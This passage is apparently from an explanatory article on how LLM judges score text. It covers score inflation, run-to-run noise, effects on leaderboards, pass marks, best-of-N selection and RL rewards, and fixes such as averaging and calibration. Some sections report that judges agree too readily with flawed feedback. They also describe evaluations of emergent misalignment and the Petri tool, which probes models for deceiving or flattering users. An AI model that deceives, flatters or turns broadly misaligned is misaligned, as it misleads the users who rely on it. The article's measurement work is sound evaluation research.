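Scores can also crowd towards the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines this tendency in clinical scoring, where patients at the extremes may most need an accurate score.

### Why judges score generously

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the crowding to grading each answer alone, because most answers seem good in isolation. They did not test this explanation, but Landesberg came close to testing it. When GPT-5 scored the answers in 7,000 pairs separately, the two scores tied 59.8% of the time. When it saw both answers and could choose either one or a tie, it chose a tie only 3.9% of the time. Among pairs whose scores had tied but whose reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time when it saw both, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores had not shown.

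The experiment also replaced a 0–100 scale with a choice, so comparison may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether comparison makes scores less generous either. Having the judge score both answers from 0 to 100 in a single prompt would test that. Comparison helped the small search models less. In 24% to 45% of pairs, they changed their preference when the two passages swapped places.

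In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Qwen3 235B gave most solutions to research-level maths problems scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the 1–10 scale. A missing comparison cannot explain why judges differ so much on the same texts.

Another proposed cause is human grading, since school marks also seldom fall below 60, but Stureborg and colleagues did not test this. A related question is whether judges overrate the work or favor high numbers regardless of their meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) proposes testing this by reversing the scale so that low numbers mean good work. A judge that overrates work would then give low numbers, while one that favors high numbers would still give them and so seem harsh.

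Training that rewards agreeable answers is a third possible cause. The most direct evidence is the before-and-after comparison by Sato and colleagues, although guessing may explain part of the difference they found. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in judges that checked feedback on students' faulty programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This fits a habit of agreeing, but the study did not vary the judges' training. Newer versions of a model are not always more generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

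Judges may also score too high because they overlook mistakes. The Arabic rubrics consisted largely of penalties for errors that an expert had found, so a judge that missed an error gave too high a score. Llama 3 8B's large errors in maths could have the same cause. Overlooked mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the exam questions, where the judges were given the right answer and, with a short prompt, still scored too high more often than too low.

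## What inconsistent scores do to rankings, pass marks and training

A common defence of noisy judges is that the noise averages out over many items, as in the earlier example where an error of 0.6 points per score shrank to about 0.02 in an average over 1,000. This holds only if the errors centre on zero and are independent, so that a score that is too high on one item does not make the next one more likely to be too high. The user must also care only about the average.

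Small departures from independence matter a great deal. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of an average over n items is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. With σ = 0.6, n = 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 0.19, ten times the figure for independent errors, and adding more items hardly reduces it. Errors could be correlated in this way if something affects a whole run, such as an update to the model.

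If a judge's errors do not average to zero, its mean score stays biased however many items it grades. When two systems are compared, this bias cancels out only if it is the same for both.

### Rankings

The argument applies best to comparing two systems by their average scores. In Yorke's test, GPT-4.1 compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Yorke turned the verdicts into a total from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models did equally well. Three identical runs in October 2026 gave GPT-4.1 mini totals of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two runs.

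The total stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. If each of the 105 changes had been a coin flip, the two counts would typically differ by about 10, so a difference of 7 is consistent with independent errors centred on zero. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

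A one-point shift can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models, using Arena-Hard's own scoring method and keeping its published judgments of those models fixed. GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs. Several neighbouring models were within about two points of each other. If every model's total varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about the spread of these three runs, two models with a true gap of one point would be ranked in the wrong order 12% of the time.

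Changing the instructions had a larger effect than rerunning them. The last column of the table gives the excess after subtracting the average rerun rate of the two prompts being compared. For example, the rerun rates for the verdict-only prompt were 21.2% and 5.6%, so the excess is 41.6 − 13.4 = 28.2 points.

| Change to the standard prompt | Change in the total | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
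|---|---|---|---|
| Add a description of the task as coding help | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Ask only for the verdict | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The 4.09-point drop is well outside the range of ordinary reruns, and testing more prompts would not remove it. The effect of putting accuracy first is harder to notice, because the total hardly moved while more outcomes changed than in a rerun. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge had a similar effect in an earlier test, where the total changed by 0.18 points and 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Over all 17 runs with GPT-4.1, which covered eight versions of the prompt, only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome every time.

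These rates are probably higher than usual because Yorke deliberately chose two models with a published result close to 50%, which makes close calls common. The study also has almost no correct answers to compare with, so it measures how often verdicts change but not which are right.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in *MÖVE*, a benchmark that compares 39 models on tasks for the German public sector, such as summarising official documents. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 items per task ten times at temperature zero. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst models were 0.21 to 0.34 apart on the three tasks, so models next to each other in the ranking were on average only 0.006 to 0.009 apart. The uncertainty from reruns alone was therefore about as large as these gaps, and Dalerci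 and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

The comparison is rough because the task scores also include measures that do not use a judge. The choice of test items also adds uncertainty that repeated judging cannot reduce. When the researchers resampled the items, the intervals for the models' scores were 0.015 to 0.037 wide. On question answering, the benchmark could not separate the top model from 15 others.

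Switching judges again changed the scores more than rerunning the same judge did. When three judges from different companies scored the same 200 samples, the spread between judges was two to four times as large as the spread between one judge's runs. On faithfulness to the source, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini marked answers down unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer.

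The judges differed in strictness and also ranked the answers differently, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68. These correlations are for single answers, so the judges might agree more closely when ranking whole models.

### When the lower-scored answer wins

A ranking can also depend on whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them. Sometimes a judge gives answer A a higher score than answer B but picks B when comparing the two directly, which leaves the user with two conflicting rankings from the same judge.

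*TrustJudge* looked for such conflicts in 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. With scores from 1 to 5, it found conflicts in 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

In *TrustJudge*, a conflict can be a pair where the lower-scored answer won, a pair with equal scores where the judge preferred one answer, or a pair with different scores where the judge called a tie. These figures combine all three, so they do not show how often the lower-scored answer won. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 tied 59.8% of pairs when it scored the answers separately, but only 3.9% when it compared them directly. At least 55.9% of the pairs would therefore be conflicts by the *TrustJudge* definition, even if the lower-scored answer never won.

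Some evidence suggests that judges miss differences more often than they reverse them. Yu and colleagues had four small models compare the best search results with unacceptable ones. The models treated the two as equal in nearly a third of cases but seldom preferred the worse one. Sampling may also have caused some of the conflicts in *TrustJudge*, whose judges ran at temperature 1, because a judge whose scores vary between runs will sometimes give a score that conflicts with its own comparison.

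A judge's comparisons can also be inconsistent, so they are not automatically more trustworthy than its scores. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. *TrustJudge* found such a cycle, or an inconsistent set of ties, in 7.2% of sets of four answers for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7% for GPT-4o. In sets of five, the figures were 15.2% and 24.3%.

A ranking by average score and a ranking by wins can also differ when the judge is perfectly consistent. If one model's answers to three questions get 8, 8 and 8, and another's get 9, 9 and 3, the first model has the higher average (8 against 7), but the second wins two of the three comparisons. A difference between the rankings therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge was inconsistent.

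### Pass marks

With a pass mark, the outcome for each item matters, so inconsistent scores are a problem even when the average is steady. The earlier item had probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for a 6, a 7 and an 8. If the pass mark is 7, a single draw passes 70% of the time, and two draws disagree about whether the item passes 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the item were graded on its expected score of 6.9 instead, it would fail.

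Different ways of handling the same score distribution therefore give very different results:

| Procedure | Chance that the item passes |
|---|---|
| One run at temperature 1 | 70% |
| One run at temperature zero | 100% |
| Majority verdict of three runs | 78% |
| Average of ten runs | 41% |
| Average of 100 runs | 9% |
| Exact expected score | 0% |

More runs make the majority verdict more likely to pass the item and the average more likely to fail it. Both results are valid because the majority verdict depends on whether most of the probability lies at 7 or above, while the average also depends on how far each score is from 7. A pass mark chosen for whole-number scores may be too strict for averages. If the user would have rounded 6.9 to 7, the equivalent mark for an average is 6.5.

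Noise can also distort the share of items that pass, even when the errors are independent and centre on zero. Suppose the pass mark is 7 and true scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of items deserve to pass. If the judge adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, 7.9% pass. There are many more items just below the pass mark than above it, so errors push more items over the mark than under it. Scoring more items would only estimate the inflated share more precisely.

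The same thing happens at the bottom of a scale. If only a few answers deserve to fall below a low cut-off, noise will usually increase the number that score below it. This matters for safety tests, which often look for rare bad behaviour.

### Safety tests that depend on a cut-off

Research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model behave badly more broadly, relies on such cut-offs. *Position* (2026) reports tests of models trained on aesthetic or scatological preferences, which contain no malicious content. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if its expected score was above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. By this rule, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological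 ones.

Even if the judge made no errors, each percentage would have a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. Using expected scores removes most of the noise from random draws, but it does not show that 30 is the right cutoff. If GPT-4o mini assigns a probability of 60% to "20" and 40% to "40", the answer gets 28 and counts as misaligned. If the probabilities are 45% and 55%, the answer gets 31 and does not count as misaligned.

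The version of the prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes 0 as "completely misaligned with human values" and 100 as "perfectly aligned", but does not explain what scores in between, such as 30, mean. It asks the judge for a number only.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored answers for misalignment instead of alignment, and an answer counted as misaligned at 70 or above. The paper took its cut-offs from earlier work and reports that its results hold with other choices, which makes it unlikely that the findings depend on a few answers that scored just over 70. The researchers also tested each model before and after training, so a constant error in the judge's scores should affect both measurements.

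Varying the cut-off cannot show whether the judge would repeat its scores, or whether people would also call the answers misaligned. It also does not make the percentages comparable with those from other studies. Relabelling a scale can change a judge's scores, so a score of 70 for misalignment may not mean the same as a score of 30 for alignment.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) questions whether the two scores measure emergent misalignment at all. It notes that a model trained on risky financial advice will probably give more of it when asked how to make a quick buck. That answer is misaligned and coherent, but it only repeats what the model learned in training. The researchers therefore had a language model label whether each answer falls outside the subject of the training data, and counted only those that do. These labels could also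 contain errors.

Judge scores are also used to test commercial models. Anthropic's Petri is an open-source tool in which one model simulates situations that might lead another to deceive or flatter a user, and a judge scores the resulting conversations. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human reviewers read the most concerning conversations and can catch false alarms, but if they read only those, they will miss bad behaviour that the judge scored as harmless.

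### Picking the best of several answers

A simple way to get better output from a model, called best-of-N selection, is to generate several answers, score them and keep the one with the highest score. Averaging scores over many prompts does not make these choices more reliable, because each choice depends on a few scores for one prompt.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer also biases its score upward. Suppose that four answers are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6. The highest score will be about 0.6 points too high on average, because it belongs to the answer with the most positive error. A user who reports the scores of answers chosen this way will overstate their quality.

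Landesberg used GPT-5's scores to pick the best of the four answers to each prompt, then compared the chosen answers with random ones:

share of the possible gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all the answers, but its choices achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain.

The overall correlation is misleading because every model tends to answer some prompts well and others poorly. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Tracking these differences can raise a judge's overall correlation, but it does not help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. If scores and quality are normally distributed, the share of the possible gain equals this within-prompt correlation,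 which would predict 27%, not far above the actual 21.0%.

Ties make the problem worse, because the program then has to pick at random. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four get the same score, the expected quality of the choice is 0.74, the same as with no judge. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, GPT-5 achieved 21.1% of the possible gain when it scored the answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them directly. Both figures include some pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, which makes the choice easier.

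Girrbach and colleagues found a similar weakness with longer lists. Five judges scored answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts. Rankings based on the judges' whole-number scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.42 with the reference rankings by GPT-5 mini.

Selecting the best of several answers can still work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges choose among answers to medical and scientific questions. Compared with a single answer, choosing the best of 4 raised the average score by 7.8 points out of 100, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. The judges' choices beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of judge, model, dataset and number of answers.

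Several differences could explain why these results are better than Landesberg's. Each question came with its own list of criteria, which gives a judge more guidance than a request for an overall score. Some of the models that wrote the answers were small, so the answers may have varied more in quality. The final grader was another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and one of the judges was a smaller model from the same family. Part of that judge's gain may therefore come from the two models favoring similar answers.

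### Choosing training data

Developers also use judges to select training examples. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, studied this process from the scores to the trained models. Three judges scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, breaking ties at random. The table shows how often two or more answers shared the top score.

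| Scale | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% |
| 1–5 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 40–47% |

When the judges could only accept or reject, most of the choices were partly random. They used even the 0–100 scale so unevenly that it produced as many ties as a scale with 7 to 10 equally common scores.

The researchers then trained 66 small models, some on data selected using one judge's scores and others on random or unfiltered data. Models trained on selected data generally beat those trained on random data. When the researchers kept half of the prompts, models trained on answers picked with 1–5 scores won on 5 to 11 more test prompts per hundred than those trained on random answers. But no scoring format was detectably better than another.

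The different formats selected mostly different examples, so shared examples don't explain this result. When the researchers kept a tenth of the prompts, any two formats' selections overlapped by only 2% on average, and two random selections would have overlapped by about 1%. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections are good enough, and that training evens out the differences. If so, the averaging argument holds fairly well here, since no single example matters much.

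However, the study could have missed small differences, because it could reliably detect only gaps of about 3 to 5 wins per hundred prompts or more. Accept-or-reject scoring trailed the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, usually by less than that.

*TrustJudge* also found a modest benefit from finer scores when it trained two models on pairs of better and worse answers picked by a judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate on a standard test, adjusted for answer length, rose from 11.2% before this training to 19.1% with 1–5 scores and 20.5% with expected scores on a 100-point scale. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 11.9% to 16.8% and 18.5%. Training on pairs picked with the coarser 1–5 scores was enough to produce most of the improvement in both models.

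### Scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), generates a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The usual version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

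If every answer in the group gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Some training combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if the judge gives the whole group the same score in this kind of training, the reward ranks the answers exactly as the test alone would.

Noise causes the opposite problem by creating score differences between equally good answers. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but by chance a judge gives one an 8 and the other seven a 7. After the division, the 8 counts as +2.65 and each 7 as −0.38. The values would be the same if one answer had scored 9 and the others 2, so a random one-point difference affects training as much as a real seven-point difference.

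Independent errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel over many questions, so they mainly slow training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, describes a way to check how much of the reward is noise. Like the intraclass correlation, this check uses repeated scores of the same answers to separate real differences between answers from the judge's random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the answers' expected scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3, real differences make up 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 20% of the variance. The developers rejected rewards in which noise dominated. They call the measure imperfect but found it helped predict whether a reward would improve during training.

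Zhang and colleagues tested how the judge's scale affects this kind of training. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question and a list of criteria for each. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 ratings produced fewer ties in every setting and led to better test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons.

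The ratings were better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence on its own, since coin flips would do at least as well 23% of the time. The result depended on the judge, with the ratings better in seven of eight comparisons using GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight using the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B. Finer scores may help only if the judge can use them sensibly.

Training on GPT-OSS-20B's ratings usually worked better than training on its true-or-false marks, even though the ratings agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, so the improvement may have come from less noise as well as fewer ties.

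Errors that do not average out to zero are more dangerous in training than in a ranking. If a judge overrates long answers, for instance, every group of answers pushes the model towards longer answers, and more training makes the problem worse. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project on peer review and authors' replies to reviewers, left language model judges out of its rewards after finding that their preferences depended on the order of the answers and changed between repeated evaluations. Averaging several evaluations would have reduced the random changes, but it would have removed the effect of order only if the order had also been swapped between evaluations.

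## Ways to get steadier and better calibrated scores

A judge with noisy scores needs a different fix from one whose scores are consistent but two points too high. Setting the temperature to zero solves neither problem, because it only hides the noise. Each method below fixes some problems but not others.

### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging shrinks the part of a score that changes from run to run. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on exams, predicts by how much. If a single run has reliability R, the average of k runs has a reliability of

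kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The formula follows from the definition of reliability as the share of variance that comes from true values. If T is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the random error, one run has a reliability of T / (T + E). Averaging k independent runs divides E by k and leaves T unchanged, so the reliability rises to T / (T + E/k), which is equivalent to the formula. With a single-run reliability of 0.6 and five runs, the formula gives 3 / 3.4, or about 0.88.

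The table applies the formula to that example and to the two judges that Yagubyan ran 50 times per answer.

| Runs averaged | Example | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Each additional run costs the same but adds less benefit. In the example, going from one run to five adds 0.28, while going from five to ten adds only 0.06.

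The "true value" in this formula is the judge's own long-run average, which may be far from the quality of the text. If a judge scores every essay two points too high, averaging its runs doesn't reduce that error. In the essay audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences between repeated runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7%, and individual judges' unusually high or low scores for particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Averaging one judge's runs reduces only the 7.8%.

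Averaging can still improve accuracy if noise was lowering it. By the earlier formula for noisy correlations, raising a judge's reliability from 0.6 to 0.88 multiplies its correlation with human ratings by √(0.88 / 0.6), or 1.21. A correlation of 0.40 would become 0.48. Lee, Hong and Thorne found roughly this kind of gain when they averaged five scores from each of five older judges. Correlation with GPT-4's scores rose in 19 of 20 combinations of judge and quality, and was unchanged in the other. Mistral, the most repeatable judge, gained the least (0.02 on average), as the formula predicts. Zephyr gained only 0.03. Noisy judges should gain the most from averaging, so the paper's explanation, that Zephyr's repeatability was low, is doubtful.

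Voting on verdicts has the same limit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested majority votes over repeated runs in which judges picked the better of two answers. With Qwen3 1.7B on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The Qwen3 judges' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs, so they repeated nearly all of their mistakes each time. For the newer MiniMax judges, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71.

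### Averaging different judges

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel could cancel errors that one judge repeats. The gain depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, a panel of k judges carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. With independent errors, that should have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

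*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation (0.206) among ten open models that compared pairs of answers, so the panel was worth 3.51 independent judges, even when its verdict was unanimous. Varying the model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

People also use the Spearman–Brown formula for panels, with the average correlation between judges in place of R. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) does this for five judges but treats the result as an upper bound, because the formula assumes the judges are interchangeable.

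Using a panel removes leniency or harshness only if the judges err in opposite directions. In the Brazilian essay audit, most of the twelve judges were too harsh, and averaging them all would give scores about 88 points below the human ones on the 1000-point scale. That is better than the harshest judge (189 points below), but six of the judges were each more accurate alone.

### Reading the score distribution

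If the provider reveals token probabilities, you can calculate the expected score from one request instead of many runs. Girrbach and colleagues call this a probability-weighted score. It removes the noise from drawing a single score and separates texts that would otherwise tie.

Wang and colleagues found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. The table shows how often judges scored the better answer in RewardBench higher, with a tie counting as half.

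| Judge | Reasoning first | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |

When the models graded without reasoning, nearly all of the gain from using the expected score instead of the most likely score came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those pairs. Since a tie counts as half right, these pairs contributed 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. A finer scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most likely scores tied more often on a 1–99 scale (20%) than on the 1–9 scale.

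The gain is smaller when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning narrows the distribution.

A second way to use the probabilities is to ask a single yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is good, and take the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where each P adds up all the tokens that express that answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.05 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. A sampled verdict would reduce this to a plain yes or no, which discards most of the information about how texts rank.

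Both methods need access to the token probabilities, and a linear probe needs more than that. While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes the activations at the point where the model is about to write its score, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on pairs of better and worse answers, which leaves the judge itself unchanged. The method works only with models that the user can run directly, because the user has to read the activations.

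### How the three methods compare

Girrbach and colleagues tested all three methods on ten sets of answer pairs. The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher score. Ties between whole-number scores were broken at random.

| Judge | Whole number, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
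| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The expected score worked best, or tied for best, for the top three judges. It also helped most of them rank 22 answers to the same prompt. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45, and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48.

The expected score was useless for Prometheus. It was trained to judge in a particular format and did not follow the new prompts, so its probabilities were not meaningful. Qwen3 14B did follow the prompts, but its expected scores ranked the 22 answers slightly backwards (−0.15). Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to badly calibrated probabilities. Qwen3 14B's yes-probabilities worked well, so the problem seems to be how it handles numbers.

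Most yes-probabilities fall close to 0 or 1, so they are good enough for choosing between two answers but are a poor measure of how good each one is. Phi-4's yes-probabilities had an average correlation of 0.52 with ratings of single answers, compared with 0.59 for both its whole-number and its expected scores. Yes-probabilities can also fail on one kind of text, as Selene's did on long answers to questions. They identified the preferred answer only 47% of the time, compared with 74% for Selene's whole-number scores.

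The probes produced usable scores from the two judges whose probabilities were unusable, but the results were uneven. Phi-4's probe was right on 88% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 59% for its whole-number scores, but on only 76% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 83% for whole numbers. Results also depended on the training data. The probe's correlation with the reference ranking was 0.43 when it was trained on the same collection of prompts as the ranking test, and 0.33 when it was trained on answers by strong and weak models. The second kind of data needs no labeling, but results with it varied considerably from one training run to the next.

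Girrbach and colleagues argue that these finer scores also solve the calibration problem, because a user can stretch and shift them without changing their order. This is only a partial solution, since working out how much to stretch and shift them still requires human ratings.

### How TrustJudge computes a score

*TrustJudge* combines the expected score with a finer scale. It aims to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons, and works as follows:

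1. The prompt asks for a score on a finer scale than the user needs, such as 1–100 instead of 1–5.
2. The program reads the probability of each possible score.
3. It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.
4. It computes the expected score.
5. It converts the result to the original scale.

Suppose the judge gives "70" a probability of 0.27, "80" 0.45 and "90" 0.18, with the other 0.10 on tokens that are not scores. Dividing the three score probabilities by their sum, 0.9, gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected score is 79. Converted from a 1–100 scale to a 1–5 scale, this is 1 + 78 × 4/99, or about 4.15. A judge asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 would probably have given the answer a 4.

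Anyone implementing the method should be careful with the published formula, because it differs from the description in the text. The text describes applying the softmax function to logits (unscaled log-probabilities), which has the same effect as the division by 0.9. The formula applies softmax to the probabilities instead, which flattens them almost completely, so a judge that put all its probability on 80 would end up with a score of 51. The formula for the last step also leaves out the starting point of the scale, so a perfect 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5, but this second error doesn't change the order of the scores.

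For direct comparisons, TrustJudge gives the judge the two answers in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose answer A wins with a probability of 0.5 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and B with 0.4 and 0.6. The usual method records a tie because the winner changes with the order. TrustJudge picks B, since its total is 1.0 and A's is 0.8. An alternative version uses the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity.

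The table shows the share of pairs on which scores and comparisons conflicted, and the share of four-answer sets with a cycle or inconsistent ties.

| Judge | Conflicts, 1–5 scores | Conflicts, G-Eval method | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Inconsistent sets, before | Inconsistent sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
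| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Most of the drop in conflicts comes from using an expected score, as G-Eval did in 2023. TrustJudge's additions lowered the conflict rate by another 0.4 to 1.6 points. The softmax step does not seem to be responsible for this further drop, because adding it to plain 1–5 scores left Llama 70B with more conflicts (17.1%) than the G-Eval method did. The same was true of Llama 8B and GPT-4o.

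Part of the improvement comes from the fact that many of the original conflicts were tied scores, and expected scores rarely tie. Breaking those ties at random would remove half of them without any new information. But the comparisons did become more accurate. GPT-4o matched the human-checked verdicts in 81.5% of pairs, up from 78.7%, and Llama 3B in 78.9%, up from 72.1%.

*TrustJudge*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs no training and no human labels. Without human labels, it cannot detect a judge that is consistently too generous in both its scores and its comparisons. It was also less effective on a reasoning model, a Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, whose conflicts fell only from 58.8% to 49.3%. Training on maths may have damaged the model's ability to judge, according to the paper.

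### Correcting individual scores with human ratings

A user needs human ratings for some of the items to correct a judge's calibration. The simplest correction adds the average difference, human score minus judge score, to each of the judge's scores. If the judge's error changes along the scale, a curve that maps judge scores to human scores is more flexible.

A common choice is isotonic regression. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) and *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) both define it as the function f that never decreases and makes the sum of

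(human score − f(judge score))²

as small as possible over the labelled items. Suppose that people rated equal numbers of texts at each judge score, with these averages:

| Judge score | Average human rating | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The human average drops as the model's score rises from 7 to 8. The fitted curve can't decrease, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint average, 6.25. A new score of 8.5 would get a value halfway between 6.25 and 8.0, or about 7.1. Any score below 6 would get 5.0, because there are no labels in that range from which to estimate a lower value.

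The correction cannot fix the order of two texts that the judge ranked wrongly, and it can create new ties, as it did here for 7 and 8. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) partly addresses this by using each answer's length along with its score. Judges often favour long answers, and accounting for length made the ranking more accurate. This approach works only for biases that someone has measured.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied this method to three judges that scored diagnoses on four qualities and were stricter than a panel of experts. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each judge and quality, using the panel's scores for 300 diagnoses by language models and 30 by ward doctors. The curves brought the average difference from the panel to zero, and the judges agreed with each other much better. But the curves raised scores while the maximum stayed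 at 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range. The method also guarantees the zero average difference, so this result is not evidence that the curves would work on new cases.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested corrections on new essays. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on the 1000-point scale, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Error on new essays |
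|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Add the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Add the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the two score distributions | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough for most of the improvement. The most flexible correction was the least effective because it fit chance patterns in the 100 essays. Every method left a large error because the model judges and people still disagreed about which essays were good.

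This matters for pass marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite.

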